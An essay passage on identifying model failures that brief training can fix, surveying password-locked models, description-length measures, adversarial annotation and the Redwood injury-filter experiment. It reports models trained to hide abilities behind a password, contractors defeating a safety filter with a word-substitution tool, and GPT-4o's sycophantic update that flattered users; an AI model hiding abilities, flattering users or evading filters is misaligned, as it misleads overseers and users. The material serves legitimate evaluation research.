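| Set *R* | Failures before | Failures after | Fall, in points | Large enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calculator's serial number, requested in many wordings | 100% | 0% | 100 | Yes |
| Serial numbers of many pupils' calculators | 100% | 100% | 0 | No |
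| February in century years such as 1800 and 1900 | 100% | 5% | 95 | Yes |
| All calendar questions, 2% of them about those years | 11.8% | 9.9% | 1.9 | No |
| Ribbon questions and hashes in equal numbers | 80% | 52.5% | 27.5 | Yes |

If the set is too narrow, a model can pass the test by memorising, because rewordings of one question all have the same answer. If the set is too broad, a real improvement barely changes the average. According to Donoway and colleagues, a lesson that lowers the loss by Δ on a share π of inputs lowers the average loss by πΔ. Here, a 95-point improvement on 2% of inputs improves the average by 1.9 points. A mixed set can also pass because of its good half, and a finder would then earn a reward for every hash it included.

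Some precautions reduce this freedom. Before training, the developers should write down what the members of *R* have in common. They should sample those members as they would occur in use, with many pupils and many calculators. If a set passes, they should split it and measure the parts. These precautions don't determine a unique correct set, but a finder will have much more trouble exploiting the boundaries if it can't redraw them after seeing the results.

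For the competition problem, *R* has to include the easier problems that lead up to the olympiad ones, so that GRPO can start with problems the model sometimes solves. The developers can then report results on the olympiad neighbours separately, to check that training improved performance on them too.

### Memorising, eliciting and teaching

When failures fall after training, the actor may have *memorised* the training answers, or training may have *elicited* an ability it already had or *taught* it a new one. Storing a serial number is memorising. The ribbon lesson is probably eliciting, because the tutor already converts the units correctly in some attempts. The leap-year lesson is teaching if the tutor doesn't know the rule for century years. It is closer to eliciting if the tutor can state the rule when asked but doesn't apply it.

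The definition excludes memorising and accepts both eliciting and teaching. Developers still have reason to distinguish the two, because eliciting usually needs much less data. Donoway and colleagues point out that developers can't tell which one a model needs from its score before training, since a latent ability and an absent one can produce the same failures. To illustrate why eliciting can take so little data, they use the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses. A model that can produce all of them may need only one example to show which kind of response the user wants.

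Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure how much a model still lacks by the length of the shortest program that brings it up to a chosen score:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of *P* : score of *P* with access to θ ≥ δ }

In this formula *T* is a task and *δ* is the target score. The program *P* may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the parameters, and its length in bits includes all of them. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the length of any program that reaches the target is only an upper bound on it.

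On a test of school arithmetic problems, three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% after their first stage of training on text. A program of 4,358 bits, about as long as a short paragraph, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. Few people would say that such a short program taught the model arithmetic. With the same methods, the best score from a 7-billion-parameter model with random parameters was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the same model after its main training.

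The smallest model needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best arithmetic score. But after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Some of that change may have come from familiarity with the test's practice problems, which were included in the later training.

The order in which a model learns can also mislead a developer who stops training early. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were missing from the training data. Early in training, the generators drew something close to one of the three kinds they had seen. Later, the researchers could get small blue circles by altering the model's internal activity, although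 the ordinary request still failed. That request worked only after more training. After a short run, a model could therefore seem to have only memorised its training data, when a longer run would have produced a general ability. The pictures were very simple, and Park and colleagues only hypothesise that the finding extends to large models.

### Password-locked models

Elicitation is hard to study in ordinary models because nobody knows in advance which abilities are hidden in them. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding abilities deliberately. They trained a strong model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. For programming, the strong model had 7 billion parameters and the weak one had 1 billion. Without the password, the strong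 model performed roughly as well as the weak one.

The experimenters then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On programming, mathematics and criticism of faulty code, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the ability, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise.

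The recovery also spread beyond the training examples. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics unlocked the others. When the experimenters locked one model on both mathematics and programming, training on either one also helped with the other. Unlocking usually carried over between subjects with different passwords, although less consistently on the multiple-choice questions. Training on a subject that had never been locked was not very effective at unlocking the others.

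These results support defining a problem spot by how a model responds to training. On an ordinary prompt, the locked model performs about as badly as the weak model it imitates, so a finder that records only failures can't tell them apart. Training can distinguish them, because a few demonstrations restored the locked model's performance, whereas the weak model had already been trained on the strong model's answers and was still weak.

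Natural failures may be harder to undo. A password is a simple switch, and the experimenters had specially trained most of the strong models to do the tasks well, which may have made the hidden behaviour easy to bring back. They checked part of this with small models that applied sequences of simple functions to numbers. Models locked from the start of training could still be unlocked, but needed two to four times as much data as models locked afterwards.

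### Two philosophical accounts of ability

The difference between eliciting and teaching is much older than machine learning. In *De Anima*, Aristotle describes two ways in which a person can be a potential knower. Someone who has never studied grammar is a potential knower because human beings can learn it, while someone who has studied it can use the knowledge whenever they wish, if nothing outside them prevents it. Instruction changes the first person, but Aristotle says the step from having knowledge to using it "ought not to be called teaching but something else".

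That something else corresponds closely to eliciting. The match isn't exact, because Aristotle's grammarian can use his knowledge at will, but a locked model can't use its knowledge without the password, and the obstacle is in its own parameters. Aristotle also sets no limit on how long the boy may take to become a general, while a developer has a budget.

A second tradition, dating from the early twentieth century, holds that being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried. Philosophers have adapted this to language models without assuming that a model literally tries. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, such as a suitable prompt, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. Varying the input can test this explanation. A model that is adding 23 and 34 should change its answer when 23 becomes 24, and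 keep it when "plus" replaces the plus sign. If the prompt also contains an instruction to answer 57 whatever the question, a reply of 57 is no evidence that the model can add.

The account separates what a model can do from what it happens to do, and its results for the test cases are sensible. A locked model has the ability, because it succeeds reliably with the password. The tutor may be able to convert units if it succeeds whenever it tries. An actor that has memorised an answer key lacks the ability the test was meant to measure. Greenblatt and colleagues use a similar working definition, in which a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that supplies the capability, such as one containing a French dictionary in a test of French vocabulary, doesn't count. They add that showing a model lacks a capability is hard, because there may be a better prompt that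 nobody has found.

Both definitions concern the model as it is now, so neither covers training. A model *could be trained* to handle a case if it would succeed after these developers trained it by this procedure within this budget. Conditionals like this have a weakness familiar from the older debate. A person might be sure to succeed if they tried, yet be unable to try, and then it seems wrong to say that they can do it. The competition problem is similar, because GRPO would strengthen a correct solution but the tutor never produces one. The definition avoids this problem because it depends on the result of a run that the developers can actually carry out.

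### Three objections

The argument for the definition assumes that affordable training can't remove every failure, that measuring against fixed thresholds can identify the failures that such training can remove, and that a finder can learn something useful about the actor from the result. Critics can challenge each of these assumptions.

Some cases are merely hard because no feasible amount of training would let a model handle them. No amount of training would let a model predict the coin toss, and the hash would take a larger training budget than anyone will ever have. A large enough model could learn any fixed list of questions by storing all the answers, but testing it on the held-out neighbours rules out counting that as success.

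The objection holds for the cases in between. The same set of olympiad problems might be merely hard for a developer with a hundred training examples but a problem spot for a developer with a million, so the first premise holds only for a given training budget.

The thresholds are arbitrary, since there is no mathematical reason to choose 20 points rather than 15. Vergara-Browne and colleagues faced the same problem in deciding how short a program and how high a score would show that a model already had an ability. They found no principled pair of values, so they plotted the best score against program length and left the choice open.

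Developers can do the same and plot the improvement against the budget. Many verdicts don't depend on the exact thresholds. The hash shows no improvement at any affordable budget, while the ribbon questions improve by 55 points after a few dozen examples. When a decision is close, developers can weigh the benefit against the price of training. For example, if pupils ask 10,000 questions of some kind each week, an improvement of 20 points prevents 2,000 wrong answers a week. As Christiano noted, a finder may need only a ranking, which requires no cut-off.

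On this view, there is no fact about whether a borderline set is really a problem spot, so two companies with different costs can classify it differently without either being mistaken. They should choose their thresholds before they see the results, or they will be tempted to choose ones that make their finder look better than it is.

**Whether a case counts as a problem spot depends on the training procedure as well as the model.** Greenblatt and colleagues provide good evidence for this. When they had no demonstrations and could only mark the locked models' attempts as right or wrong, reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden programming ability. It did much worse in mathematics, where the model being imitated was so weak that the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward. Good demonstrations had easily unlocked the same mathematical ability. The locked mathematics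 problems therefore look like a problem spot when good demonstrations are available, and may look merely hard when they aren't.

Donoway and colleagues face the same objection, because their measure also depends on the training algorithm. They defend this dependence on the ground that procedures differ in how much they extract from the same data, and they recommend keeping the algorithm fixed in comparisons. The same defence works here, because the finder serves developers who want to know what training can fix with their own procedure and budget. If they hold both constant, any consistent difference between two sets of inputs must come from the inputs and the actor.

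One drawback of this defence is that a verdict doesn't automatically transfer to another laboratory. Another is that a negative verdict is weaker than a positive one. One successful run, if it can be repeated, is enough to show that training can fix a set of failures, but an unsuccessful run shows only that this procedure did not fix them. The developers should therefore try at least one other procedure, preferably with worked solutions, before they tell the finder to stop looking there.

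## Asking users, annotators and experts

Developers don't have the resources to do a training run for every failure a finder returns. Asking people takes fewer resources, and it was Christiano's first suggestion. People can often say whether an answer was wrong and whether the actor should be able to handle the request, but they can't tell from a conversation what training would change.

### Complaints and ratings

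Users know what they wanted, so they are good judges of whether a request was reasonable. They are worse judges of whether the answer was right, because they often don't know the answer when they ask.

Suppose users ask a certain kind of question *n* times and the actor fails a share *f* of them. Users complain about a share *s* of the failures and a share *a* of the good answers. The number of complaints is then

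C = *n*[*fs* + (1 − *f*)*a*]

In an invented example, pupils ask the mathematics tutor each of three kinds of question 10,000 times. The tutor fails 60% of the ribbon questions. Pupils can check those answers in their textbook, and they report 5% of the failures, or 300. The tutor fails every leap-year question, but few pupils know that 1900 wasn't a leap year, so they report only 0.5% of the failures, or 50. When pupils ask it to do their homework for them, the tutor correctly declines, and 4% of them complain, or 400. A finder that ranked these by number of complaints would put the correct refusals first and the leap-year mistake last.

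Even a justified complaint may have little to do with the model. Pascual, Bercher and colleagues (2023), in *An Active Learning Pipeline for NLU Error Detection in Conversational Agents*, point out that a chatbot can misread a request without spoiling the conversation. A conversation can also fail because of another part of the system, in which case retraining the part that reads requests wouldn't help.

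Ratings can do more damage when they become part of the reward. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and three days later began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Willison's blog entry *2nd May 2025* (2025) quotes the company's view that this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believed that the new reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

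According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off" before the release, but users who tried it in a comparison with the old version rated it well, and those ratings persuaded the company to go ahead. Because the update combined several changes, the episode can't show how much harm the ratings did by themselves, but it does show that users can prefer a worse model. A thumbs-down is a reasonable place to start looking for failures, as long as somebody else checks the conversation, but a thumbs-up is weak evidence that an answer was good.

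### Annotators who try to fool the model

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid crowdworkers to write examples that a model would get wrong. The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a short passage and a statement and decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Each writer received a passage and one of the three labels, and had to write a statement that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. After each attempt, the writer saw the model's probabilities and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.

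The easiest way to "fool" a model is to write a statement that doesn't fit its label. So whenever the model disagreed with the writer, two other people checked the example. If both supported the writer, the example counted as a real error, and if they split, a third person decided. If the checkers agreed on a different label, they overruled the writer, and the researchers kept the example for training but not for testing. They discarded examples on which nobody agreed. Writers earned a bonus only for errors the checkers confirmed, so the checkers served as the validity check *v*(*x*) in the finder's reward.

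After each round, the researchers trained a new model on the examples collected so far and set the writers to work on that.

| Round | Target model | Examples the model seemed to get wrong | Errors the checkers confirmed | Share of apparent errors not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 38% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 16.6% | 8.1% | 51% |
| 3 | RoBERTa, with more training data | 17.5% | 8.6% | 51% |

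As with broken test items, the share of failures that were invalid grew once the model improved. In the second and third rounds, a developer who skipped the checking would have collected slightly more false failures than real ones.

To measure agreement between the writers and the first two checkers, Nie and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

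The agreement score is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The three rounds scored 0.72, 0.69 and 0.68, about the same as older datasets of this kind. An expert in linguistics who reviewed 500 confirmed examples from each round still found 3% to 4% of them ambiguous or debatable.

Checkers can't correct a mistake or habit they share with the writer. One passage describes a man called Greg who gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing, and the statement to be labelled is that he gave some of it. The model labelled the statement correct, which is logically right, since anyone who gave all of it gave some of it. The writer and both checkers labelled it incorrect, because "some" usually suggests "not all" in conversation. Training on this example would teach the model a convention of speech, which the developers may or may not want.

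Many of the confirmed errors look like a problem spot, because training fixed them and hardly changed accuracy on two older tests. After RoBERTa trained on some of the second-round examples, its accuracy on held-out examples from that round rose from 19.3% to 44.3%. In the third round, the same approach raised accuracy on held-out examples from 20.4% to 44.4%.

There are two reasons to be cautious about those gains. First, the writers had picked examples that fooled RoBERTa, so it started far below the 33% that guessing would give, and almost any change to the model would have raised its score. BERT, which was not the target in those rounds, gained only about 13 points on each. Second, a version of RoBERTa trained without the passages scored 46.3% and 42.8% on the two rounds, almost as much as the 48.9% and 44.4% of the version trained with them. Nobody can work out the right label without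 the passage, so much of the improvement may have come from clues in how people word true and false statements. Nie and colleagues conclude instead that the examples were too hard for the models of the time, which may also be true.

They also conclude that more examples alone would not remove some of RoBERTa's weaknesses. The checkers had confirmed these errors in the same way as the ones that training removed, and their answers did not distinguish the two kinds.

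### Redwood's injury experiment

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, a text generator read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A filter scored each continuation on how likely it was to describe a character being injured. The researchers first trained the filter on about 166,000 labelled snippets, mostly from fan fiction, and then hired contractors to attack it.

At first the contractors wrote snippets unaided. They could submit one if they believed it described an injury and the filter scored it below 0.05. The researchers then had GPT-3 paraphrase these snippets and kept only the paraphrases that the filter accepted. In the last stage, contractors rewrote existing violent snippets with a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements in order of how far each would lower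 the score.

The filter was often right about the snippets that contractors thought had fooled it. Labellers marked only 46% of the 1,492 handwritten training snippets and 62% of the 4,904 rewrites as injurious.

Training on all three sets roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The filter performed about the same on ordinary text. In a test set of 100,033 snippets, it missed two of the 2,447 injurious ones both before and after the adversarial training.

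In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Filan interviewed the experiment's lead author, who called the results "a little bit disappointing" compared with the team's hopes. Ziegler thought the definition of injury had been too broad. It included many ambiguous cases, which the contractors could use to succeed. In a sample of ten snippets that got past the final filter, the worst only implied that a character's father had died some time before. Ziegler would have preferred a narrow definition of catastrophe for the test and a wider one for training, to leave a margin of safety.

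The contractors also tended to reuse a few tactics. When the researchers used the tool themselves and tried different tactics, they found much more obvious injuries that the filter still missed. A long search by paid annotators therefore doesn't show that no serious failures remain.

Many of the failures were probably too hard for this filter, which had only 304 million parameters, and the researchers expected a larger one to do substantially better. They later found that the filter had learned little from the rewrites. With a cut-off of 0.5, it still passed more than 99% of the held-out rewrites, although labellers had marked most of them injurious. The published improvement relied on a much stricter cut-off of about 0.002. The contractors had found real mistakes, but some may have been problem spots only for a larger model.

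### Confident mistakes

Searching where a model is uncertain misses the mistakes it makes with confidence. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a game that paid people to find such mistakes in two classifiers, one for web pages with hate speech and one for pages with adult content. Finding them through random checks is impractical. If one page in a thousand contains hate speech and the classifier misses 5% of those, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 pages to find one miss.

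The first versions of the game paid a flat bonus for every error. Players mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easier to find than harmful pages it had missed. Some sent in random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The researchers then separated the two kinds of error and paid up to 50 cents per page, in proportion to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. Trusted judges checked the submissions.

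In the final version, 27% of the pages submitted for hate speech were classifier errors, compared with 9% in a sample spread evenly across the classifier's confidence scores. For adult content, the figures were over 25% and 16%. The classifier was completely confident in about a quarter of the errors that players found.

To see whether these errors had anything in common, Attenberg and colleagues also trained a new model on some of the pages that players had found and tested it on the rest. It did well, so the errors formed patterns that a model could learn. The experiment is close to a test on held-out neighbours, but because it used a new model, it doesn't show that the original classifier could have learned the same patterns without getting worse at its other work.

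In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) compared people with GPT-3.5 at diagnosing a language model's confident errors. They found the errors automatically, partly by changing words or letters in the input. They then asked either people or GPT-3.5 to explain each error, suggest a different weakness the model might have, and write new training examples for both. The extra examples amounted to 2% of the training data.

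Examples from people reduced confident errors on test data by 15.8% on average, and examples from GPT-3.5 reduced them by 22.4%, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. These averages seem to give most weight to the tasks with the most errors. If each of the twelve comparisons counts equally, the published figures give average reductions of about 22% for people and 23% for GPT-3.5. The 168 participants cost $1,072, while GPT-3.5 cost $46.

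People did better than GPT-3.5 at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in one case their examples removed 56% of the confident errors, while GPT-3.5's removed 11%. They did worst on a language inference task that several of them had misunderstood, where their examples once increased the errors by 5%. So a developer can now hand much of the explaining and writing to a model, at least where people find the task unfamiliar. The experiment didn't test whether a model can replace people in deciding what the actor is for.

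### Letting users mark the boundary

Khani and Ribeiro, in *Collaborative Alignment of NLP models*, give that decision to users. Their system, CoAlign, helps a user to teach a model a *concept*, such as the rule that mentioning a religion doesn't make a sentence positive or negative. The user supplies a few labelled sentences, and CoAlign trains a small *local* model on them. The actor, which has to handle everything else as well, is the *global* model. GPT-3 writes new sentences on the same subject, and CoAlign favours those on which the two models disagree most, as measured by

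*d*(*x*) = |*f*_global(*x*) − *f*_local(*x*)|

The user labels each sentence, or rejects it if it falls outside the concept. If the global model was wrong, the user has found a failure. If the local model was wrong, the earlier examples had not fully specified the concept. CoAlign then updates both models and repeats the process until they stop disagreeing. It sometimes also shows the user cases on which the models agree, since both can be wrong.

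One test began with product reviews in which every mention of skin was negative and every mention of battery life was positive. Adding more reviews of the same kind lowered the global model's accuracy on the full range of skin and battery reviews from 82.6% to 80.7%. CoAlign raised it to 94.5%, although a larger model stood in for the user. When the system had to choose from a fixed pool of examples, choosing by disagreement was barely better than choosing by the model's uncertainty (91.9% against 91.6% on language inference, and 88.2% against 87.9% on reviews).

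Khani and Ribeiro also had four people use CoAlign for five to seven rounds each. In the early rounds, the users could tell which of the two models was wrong. The models' disagreements then moved towards the edge of each concept, until the users no longer knew the right label. A finder should stop there, because nobody can say whether the actor's answer is a failure.

The local model also gives a hint about training that the user can't. If a small model gets a case right after training on a few dozen examples, the actor can probably learn it too. But that evidence comes from a training run, even though a person chose the examples.

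### What experts can predict

Experts can rule out some failures as problem spots. A cryptographer knows that no training will let the tutor reverse a hash, and a mathematics teacher can see that an answer key is wrong. It is much harder for them to tell that training could fix a failure. The teacher knows that one lesson on units would correct most pupils' mistake about the ribbon, but the tutor may not learn as a pupil does. Examining the failures may not settle the question either, because the password-locked models' failures looked much like those of models that really lacked the ability.

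None of these experiments tested whether experts can predict which failures training will remove. Redwood's project came closest, and its experts were too optimistic about what adversarial training would achieve. Developers could test this by asking experts, before each training run, how likely each set of failures is to improve. If an expert's probabilities are accurate, about 16 of every 20 sets given an 80% chance should improve.

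Experts can use their time better by reviewing failures in groups. Pascual and colleagues compared a chatbot's reading of each request with those of two larger models, then grouped the requests on which the three disagreed by topic. In one group, users wanted to see their calendar but the chatbot thought they were asking to delete an event, a mistake that an expert can immediately see matters. In a simulation with data from the car industry, labelling the 36% of requests that the method selected gave the same accuracy as labelling them all.

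### Errors that nobody notices

People report only the errors they can see, which is a serious objection to relying on them. Suppose the tutor makes 150 mistakes a day, users notice 100 of them, and training removes 90 of those 100. Complaints fall by 90%, but mistakes fall by only 60%, and users don't notice five out of six of those that remain. If ratings are part of the reward, training may even reinforce such mistakes. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o episode describes models that exploit the quirks of human evaluators to make a response look better without improving it.

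The usual reply is that people can judge whether a question is within the model's scope, and that no signal inside the model can provide that judgement. The dosage question supports both the objection and the reply. A parent can't tell that the dose is wrong, and may give a clear, confident answer a thumbs-up. An annotator would accept a bonus for the same answer, and checkers who knew the right dose would confirm the error without asking whether a mathematics tutor should name doses at all. But someone who knows what the tutor is for can see, without knowing any pharmacology, that it should send the parent to a pharmacist. That judgement doesn't depend on noticing the error, so the objection doesn't affect it. The person does need a way to record the judgement, though, because a button that only rejects the question would also throw away the chance to teach the tutor to decline.

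The wrong answer key tests whether people can recognise a valid failure. A pupil who trusts the printed 34 will report the tutor's correct 36 as a mistake. Two checkers who work out 15% of 240 for themselves will overrule the key, but they may defer to it if they see it first. If the key's answers come from adding successive discounts together, checkers who make the same mistake will confirm them, and the developers will need a teacher to catch it.

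The objection is therefore a good reason not to depend on people to find failures, but a weak reason not to ask them to judge failures found in other ways. Developers can catch some of the unnoticed errors by having experts check a random sample of answers against reliable references, regardless of how users rated them. This method is practical only for fairly common mistakes, because if one answer in a thousand is wrong, an expert has to check about a thousand answers to find each error.

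## Training briefly and measuring the improvement

Developers can run the before-and-after comparison from the definition on a small scale by training a copy of the actor on a few dozen or a few hundred examples of the suspect kind. Christiano proposed this in a single sentence. Researchers in natural language processing worked out a full procedure to find out why models did badly on certain tests.

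### Inoculation by fine-tuning

In the late 2010s, researchers published many *challenge datasets*, collections of altered test questions that people still find easy but models often get wrong. A low score on one could mean that the model was incapable of handling such questions, or only that its training data had never included any. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed training the model on a small amount of the challenge data to find out which.

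The experimenter starts with a model trained on an ordinary dataset and measures its accuracy on the ordinary test and the challenge test. The difference is the performance gap. The experimenter then trains the model further on a small number of challenge examples, up to 1,000, stopping when its score on the ordinary task hasn't improved for five passes through the data, and repeats both tests. Liu and colleagues describe three clear outcomes.

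| Outcome | Challenge score | Ordinary score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises almost to the ordinary score | Stays high | The original training data lacked variety |
| 2 | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | This kind of model can't adapt to such inputs |
| 3 | May rise or not | Falls | The two datasets conflict, or the model has learned a shortcut |

If the inputs are within the actor's intended uses, Outcome 1 meets the definition of a problem spot. Outcome 2 fails the condition on improvement, and Outcome 3 fails the condition on harm elsewhere.

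Liu and colleagues tried the method on six challenge sets, five for natural language inference (the task in Nie and colleagues' experiment) and one for reading comprehension. They used two small neural networks for each task.

| Challenge set | What is different about the questions | Effect of the extra training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" at the end of the statement | Closes most of the gap | 1 |
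| Negation | "and false is not true" at the end of the statement | Closes most of the gap | 1 |
| Spelling errors | A misspelled word | Little change | 2 |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times at the end of the passage | Little change | 2 |
| Numerical reasoning | Comparisons of quantities | Closes the gap, but the ordinary score falls | 3 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading sentence at the end of the passage | Closes about 60% of the gap, but the ordinary score falls | 3 |

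On the word-overlap and negation sets, one of the models closed more than 90% of the gap after training on only 100 more examples, less than 0.03% of the number it had originally trained on. Before the extra training, its failures on these sets would have looked no easier to fix than its failures on misspelled words.

The numerical result was suspicious because a small network is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 examples. Liu and colleagues found that three rules could answer 82% of the questions without arithmetic. The rules say that the statement contradicts the passage if neither contains "more than" or "less than", that the passage doesn't settle the matter if the statement contains one of those phrases, and that the statement follows otherwise. The fall in the ordinary score exposed this shortcut, but testing on held-out neighbours did not, because those questions came from the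 same source and allowed the same shortcut. A set in which nearly every answer is the same has a similar weakness, because the model can learn to give that answer every time.

Outcome 2 shows only that one training method with at most 1,000 examples did not help, and the stopping rule could have ended training before the model had learned much from the challenge data. For misspellings, Liu and colleagues also tried an obvious remedy, a version of one network that read words letter by letter, but it did no better.

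Later experiments have not always had clear results. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021), in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, studied a model that reads a table of facts from Wikipedia and decides whether a statement about it is true. They edited tables by hand so that the right answer changed. Training on 300 examples with altered tables raised accuracy on the hand-edited ones from 44.0% to 52.1%, but accuracy on the ordinary test fell from 74.9% to 67.3%. Training on altered statements raised accuracy on statements whose right answer had changed, but lowered it on altered statements whose right answer had stayed the same.

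Gupta and colleagues conclude that the task needs better models or better training methods. But part of the harm may come from inoculation itself, because it trains only on challenge examples. In a real training run, developers would mix in ordinary examples to preserve what the model can already do. They should do the same in the brief run before attributing an Outcome 3 to the actor.

### Improvement and speed

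Christiano's suggestion was to see whether the actor improves *quickly*. Research on artificial curiosity has an older version of this idea. An agent that earns a reward whenever its predictions are wrong may spend all its time watching a television that shows static, because nobody can predict static. In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in the agent's predictions instead. *Learning progress* on an activity is the agent's error some time ago minus its error now:

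progress = *e*(*t* − *k*) − *e*(*t*)

An agent makes no progress on static or on an activity it has already mastered. A finder that used this measure would ignore the coin toss because a model can't make progress on that either.

Progress over a fixed period is a crude measure of speed because it depends on when the developers measure it. Donoway and colleagues instead use the whole course of training. Their measure, *excess description length* (EDL), comes from a problem in data compression.

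Alice has a list of questions with the right answers, while Bob has only the questions. They own identical copies of a model, and Alice wants to send Bob the answers in as few bits as possible. If the model gives an answer probability *p*, a well-designed code can send it in about log₂(1/*p*) bits, so an answer with a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits. This is the same as the model's loss, measured in bits. After each answer, Alice and Bob train their copies on it in exactly the same way. The copies therefore stay identical, and if the model is learning, later answers cost less. The total cost of *n* answers is

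MDL = ℓ(θ₀; *x*₁, *y*₁) + ℓ(θ₁; *x*₂, *y*₂) + … + ℓ(θₙ₋₁; *x*ₙ, *y*ₙ)

where ℓ is the loss on one example and θᵢ stands for the parameters after training on the first *i* examples. MDL is short for minimum description length.

Not all of those bits taught the model something general. Even after training, the model would need some bits to encode the answers to *n* new questions of the same kind. If its average loss on held-out questions is L_test, that remaining cost is *n* × L_test, and the excess is

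EDL = MDL − *n* × L_test

Suppose the tutor trains on five questions about century years.

| Question | Probability of the right answer just before training on it | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/32 | 5 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 |

The total is 12 bits. Suppose the trained tutor's average loss on held-out questions is 0.6 bits, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 66%. The excess is then 12 − 5 × 0.6 = 9 bits.

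EDL adds up how much worse the tutor was before each question than at the end of training, which here is 4.4 + 2.4 + 1.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 9 bits. For the same final improvement, a tutor that learns more slowly has a higher EDL. A tutor that learned everything from the first question would have a loss of 5 bits on that question and 0.6 on each of the other four, for an EDL of 4.4. A tutor that learned nothing until it had trained on the fifth would have a total loss of 25 bits, for an EDL of 22. All three tutors improve by 4.4 bits per question. Dividing EDL by that improvement gives 1 for the fastest tutor, about 2 for the original and 5 for the slowest, which is roughly the number of examples each one needed. The developers are looking for sets with a large improvement and a small EDL relative to it.

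With so few examples, the result depends heavily on which ones come first, so developers should shuffle them, repeat the run several times and report the spread. If the tutor fails about half of 50 held-out questions, the change in its score from before to after training has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points, so an improvement of 20 points is only just distinguishable from luck. With 200 questions, the standard error is at most 5 points.

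### Random labels, decisive examples and format

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified models of learning to show how EDL behaves. If the labels are random, as with the coin toss, each answer takes 1 bit to encode both before and after training, so EDL is zero. A tutor that memorised past tosses and became overconfident about new ones would have a loss above 1 bit on held-out tosses, which could make its EDL negative.

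As a control, developers can shuffle the answers among the questions, train again and check that EDL falls to about zero. If much of it remains, the model has learned something that doesn't depend on the questions, for example that 28 is the most common answer.

One well-chosen example can rule out many possible rules. Suppose a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them gives February 28 days in 1900. The learner then gives the answer 28 a probability of 1/1,024. Learning that 28 is correct provides 10 bits of information and rules out every other rule. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit on average, but an answer the learner thought very unlikely can carry many. This helps to explain how a single demonstration could unlock a password-locked model, which already had the right behaviour available and only had to learn which one to use.

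Training can produce a large gain on one part of a broad test and still give low EDL on the whole test if those inputs are rare, as happened with the calendar questions.

Learning the format of an answer can make a small improvement look large. Suppose the answer key expects "The answer is 8 pieces", but the tutor writes "8". Its loss on the full sentence will fall sharply over the first few examples as the tutor learns the wording, even if it gets no better at converting units. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, here the "8".

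### Eliciting and teaching, measured in bits

When training elicits an ability the model already has, EDL is small relative to the improvement, and EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows. When training teaches something new, EDL is larger, and EDL per example may rise for a while because early examples become more useful once the model has learned other parts of the task. These patterns don't always distinguish the two cases, since learning a format can also make EDL per example fall early before it rises.

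Donoway and colleagues summarise experiments on models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters in which these patterns appeared. In the most informative experiment, a model was taught multiplication first. Training could then elicit a later task that the model would otherwise have had to learn, and the information needed for that task fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, which applies the same measure to arithmetic, science questions and several other kinds of task, also found that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach much of a model's best performance.

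Another way to separate the two is to limit how many parameters training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training a few thousand to tens of thousands recovered 95%. So few parameters can store little new knowledge, which means a large improvement from training them suggests that the model already had the ability.

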